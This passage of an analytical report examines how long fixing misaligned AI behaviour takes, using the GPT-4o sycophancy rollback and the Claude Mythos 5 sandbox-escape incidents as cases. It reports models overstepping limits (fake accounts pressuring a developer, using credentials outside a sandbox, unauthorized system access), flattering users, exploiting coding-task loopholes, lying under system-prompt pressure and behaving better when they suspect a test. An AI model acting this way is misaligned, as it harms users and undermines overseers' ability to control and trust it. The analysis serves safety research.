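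Persona features are closer to values because a single feature affects behavior on many subjects. But Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched what any single feature produced. The features' names are also interpretations, which people and language models chose by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Adding a feature at every token shows that it can change behavior, but not that the model relies on it without intervention.

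Wang and colleagues point out that their conditions were favorable. They already knew what the misbehavior was, could produce it easily, and were comparing models separated by only a short fine-tuning. Longer training might change a model so much that features learned from the earlier version no longer fit it. As a harder test, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Wang and colleagues don't know how well this approach would find the features behind unforeseen misbehavior.

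Internal evidence can disprove a full recovery more easily than it can confirm one. If a toxic feature is more active in a repaired model than in the original, the model hasn't returned to its earlier state, even if it passes every behavioral test. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained to exploit loopholes in coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic feature had become more active, and the model showed more deception on other tests. A return of all the known features to their original levels is much weaker evidence of full recovery, because the change that matters could be in one of the roughly two million features that nobody has examined.

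## How long correction has taken in deployed systems

The fastest laboratory repair took a little over a minute of computing, and it was finished once the researchers had a better model on their own machines. A company with a released model also has to notice the problem, decide what to do, and get a corrected version to users. This took OpenAI about five days when it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Anthropic took five months to largely correct a fault in Claude Mythos 5, which it did through later models.

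### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was drift, even though the problem wasn't with refusals, because further training had changed the model's behavior in a way nobody intended.

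OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

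Those A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked, because one of the measures was the share of thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get. The model could score well on that measure even if its answers weren't good for the people rating them.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
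| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is not what it expected, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts to return to the earlier version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have the earlier version, and paying users are due to follow that day |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its early assessment of the causes |

The details for Tuesday come from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Decoder (2025) reported. They fit OpenAI's statement that the full rollback took around 24 hours.

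With these dates, the sum for exposure time becomes

3 days to notice + 0 days to diagnose + 2 days to decide and restore = about 5 days

Diagnosis added no time to the correction because OpenAI could go back to a saved copy without knowing the cause. Retraining would have required at least a good guess at the cause, and even the early assessment came out three days after the earlier version had returned. There is also no separate figure for time spent checking the earlier version, which had already been in use before the update. OpenAI spent the 24 hours of the rollback keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems.

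Most of the five days passed before anyone had decided to make a repair. As in the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a one-minute repair would hardly have changed the total. It might even have added time, because OpenAI would have had to test the retrained model before releasing it to the same users.

The prompt change took effect a little over three days after the release began, sooner than the return to the old version. OpenAI says the change was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gives no measurement of how much it helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a partial fix two days earlier could have mattered to many people.

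The rollback also removed whatever was good in the update, and the restored model wasn't necessarily free of sycophancy, since OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI said it would also revise its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither account gives a date for a retrained version, so the five days cover only the withdrawal of the update, not the retraining.

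The lasting changes were mostly to testing. OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to letting problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on testing by hand and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These measures should help OpenAI notice a similar fault before any users are exposed to it, which would save more time than a faster repair. But they were still promises in May 2025, so OpenAI's account from that month can't show how well they worked.

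### Correction by a successor model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking (Schenck, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, 2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had overstepped the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For example, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts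 on its public models.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), exactly five months after Mythos 5. It did much better on a related test, in which an agent works inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

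Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described a more detailed test. Siren gives a model routine tasks in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. The prompts may stress urgency or tell the model to search for what it needs, but they never permit it to leave the sandbox. The test distinguishes reaching outside from misaligned use, which means using what is there without a reasonable justification. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports the rates of misaligned use.

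| Model | Release in 2026 | Time since Mythos 5 | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | – | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 12 weeks | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 5 months | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The range in the last row also covers the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their behavior after they found a way out improved the most.

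Five months is thirty times as long as OpenAI took, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic publicly described the first incident with Mythos 5 on July 30, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That was 51 days after the model's release and 102 days before the release of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic didn't spend all 102 days on this fault, because a new model also adds new abilities and is released on a commercial schedule. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, so its work doesn't show whether the sandbox behavior had improved by then.

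The steps also overlapped, which the simple sum doesn't allow for. Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI runs on October 23, 80 days after AISI's report. By then Mythos 5.1 was on sale and the early version of 5.2 existed. Anthropic still isn't sure why the newer models do better in Siren. Its researchers think supervised examples and reinforcement learning about respecting boundaries may have helped, but they have yet to work out the other causes.

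A successor can also bring new faults. Mythos 5.1 halved the rate of misaligned use, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed system prompts instructing it to lie. Repair with a handful of refusals carries less of this risk because it changes much less of the model.

Anthropic's tests suggest that safer behavior did not require a five-month wait. Anthropic cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96% with a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and instructed the model to stop and report if it lacked access. It then added a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and an automatic check on commands before they run. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to 0% for the other five models, so the oldest model with these measures did better than the newest without them.

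But these measures don't change the model's weights, so a customer who omits them gets the old behavior back. To address some child-safety problems in Mythos 5, Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt first and left training changes to future models, the same order OpenAI planned for sycophancy.

### Why suspicion of a test makes improvement harder to confirm

Mythos 5.2's improvement may not be a real correction, because the model more often acts on a suspicion that it is being tested than Mythos 5.1 did, and it may not behave as well outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with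 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Suppose that a model treats a share t of the test scenarios as tests and misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate u in the rest. The measured rate is then

measured rate = t · a + (1 − t) · u

In ordinary use, a model has less reason to suspect a test, so the rate that matters most is u, how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one. You can't work out u from the measured rate alone, because the measured rate also depends on t, the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and a, how often it misbehaves in those. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so a = 0 and u = measured rate / (1 − t). A measured rate of 1.6% would then mean that u is 2.8% if t is 43%, but 16%, or about one in six unsuspected scenarios, if t is 90%.

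The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much suspicion would explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.1 had a = 0 and t = 35% in Siren, its 12.7% would imply u = 19.5%. Raising t to 43% without changing u would lower the measured rate only to 11.1%. Mythos 5.2 would have to treat 92% of the scenarios as tests to bring the rate down to 1.6%. Judging by the audit figures, better training seems the more likely explanation for most of the drop. But those figures come from different scenarios, and a sandbox with an obvious hole and a tempting file outside it may look much more like a test than an ordinary audit does.

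Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but offers little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of its effect. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

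More scenarios of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because they would only make the measured rate more precise. The problem resembles conditional misalignment, except that here the cue, signs of a test, would suppress the bad behavior instead of triggering it. Retesting newer models in a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, as Anthropic did, has the same weakness if the models can tell it is a replay. Ordinary use would provide better evidence, but serious misbehavior is rare there, so confirming an improvement takes a lot of monitoring over a long period.

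### Faults that take longer to notice

OpenAI noticed its fault in three days, under conditions that made it easier to notice. The change was sudden, it affected ordinary conversations, and very many people could compare the new answers with the previous week's. The dates for both cases also come from the companies, which may have had private warnings before their stated discovery dates. The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o were one such warning.

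Another incident at Anthropic shows that a problem can go unnoticed for months even with complete records. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the scan left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found no further cases as serious. The incident was a single event in a test, not drift in a released model.

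Slow drift could be harder to notice than either. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If each had made the model slightly more sycophantic, every version might have looked acceptable compared with the one before. Neither company's record covers a decline of this kind. Times calculated from known cases will tend to be too short because they leave out drift that nobody has noticed.
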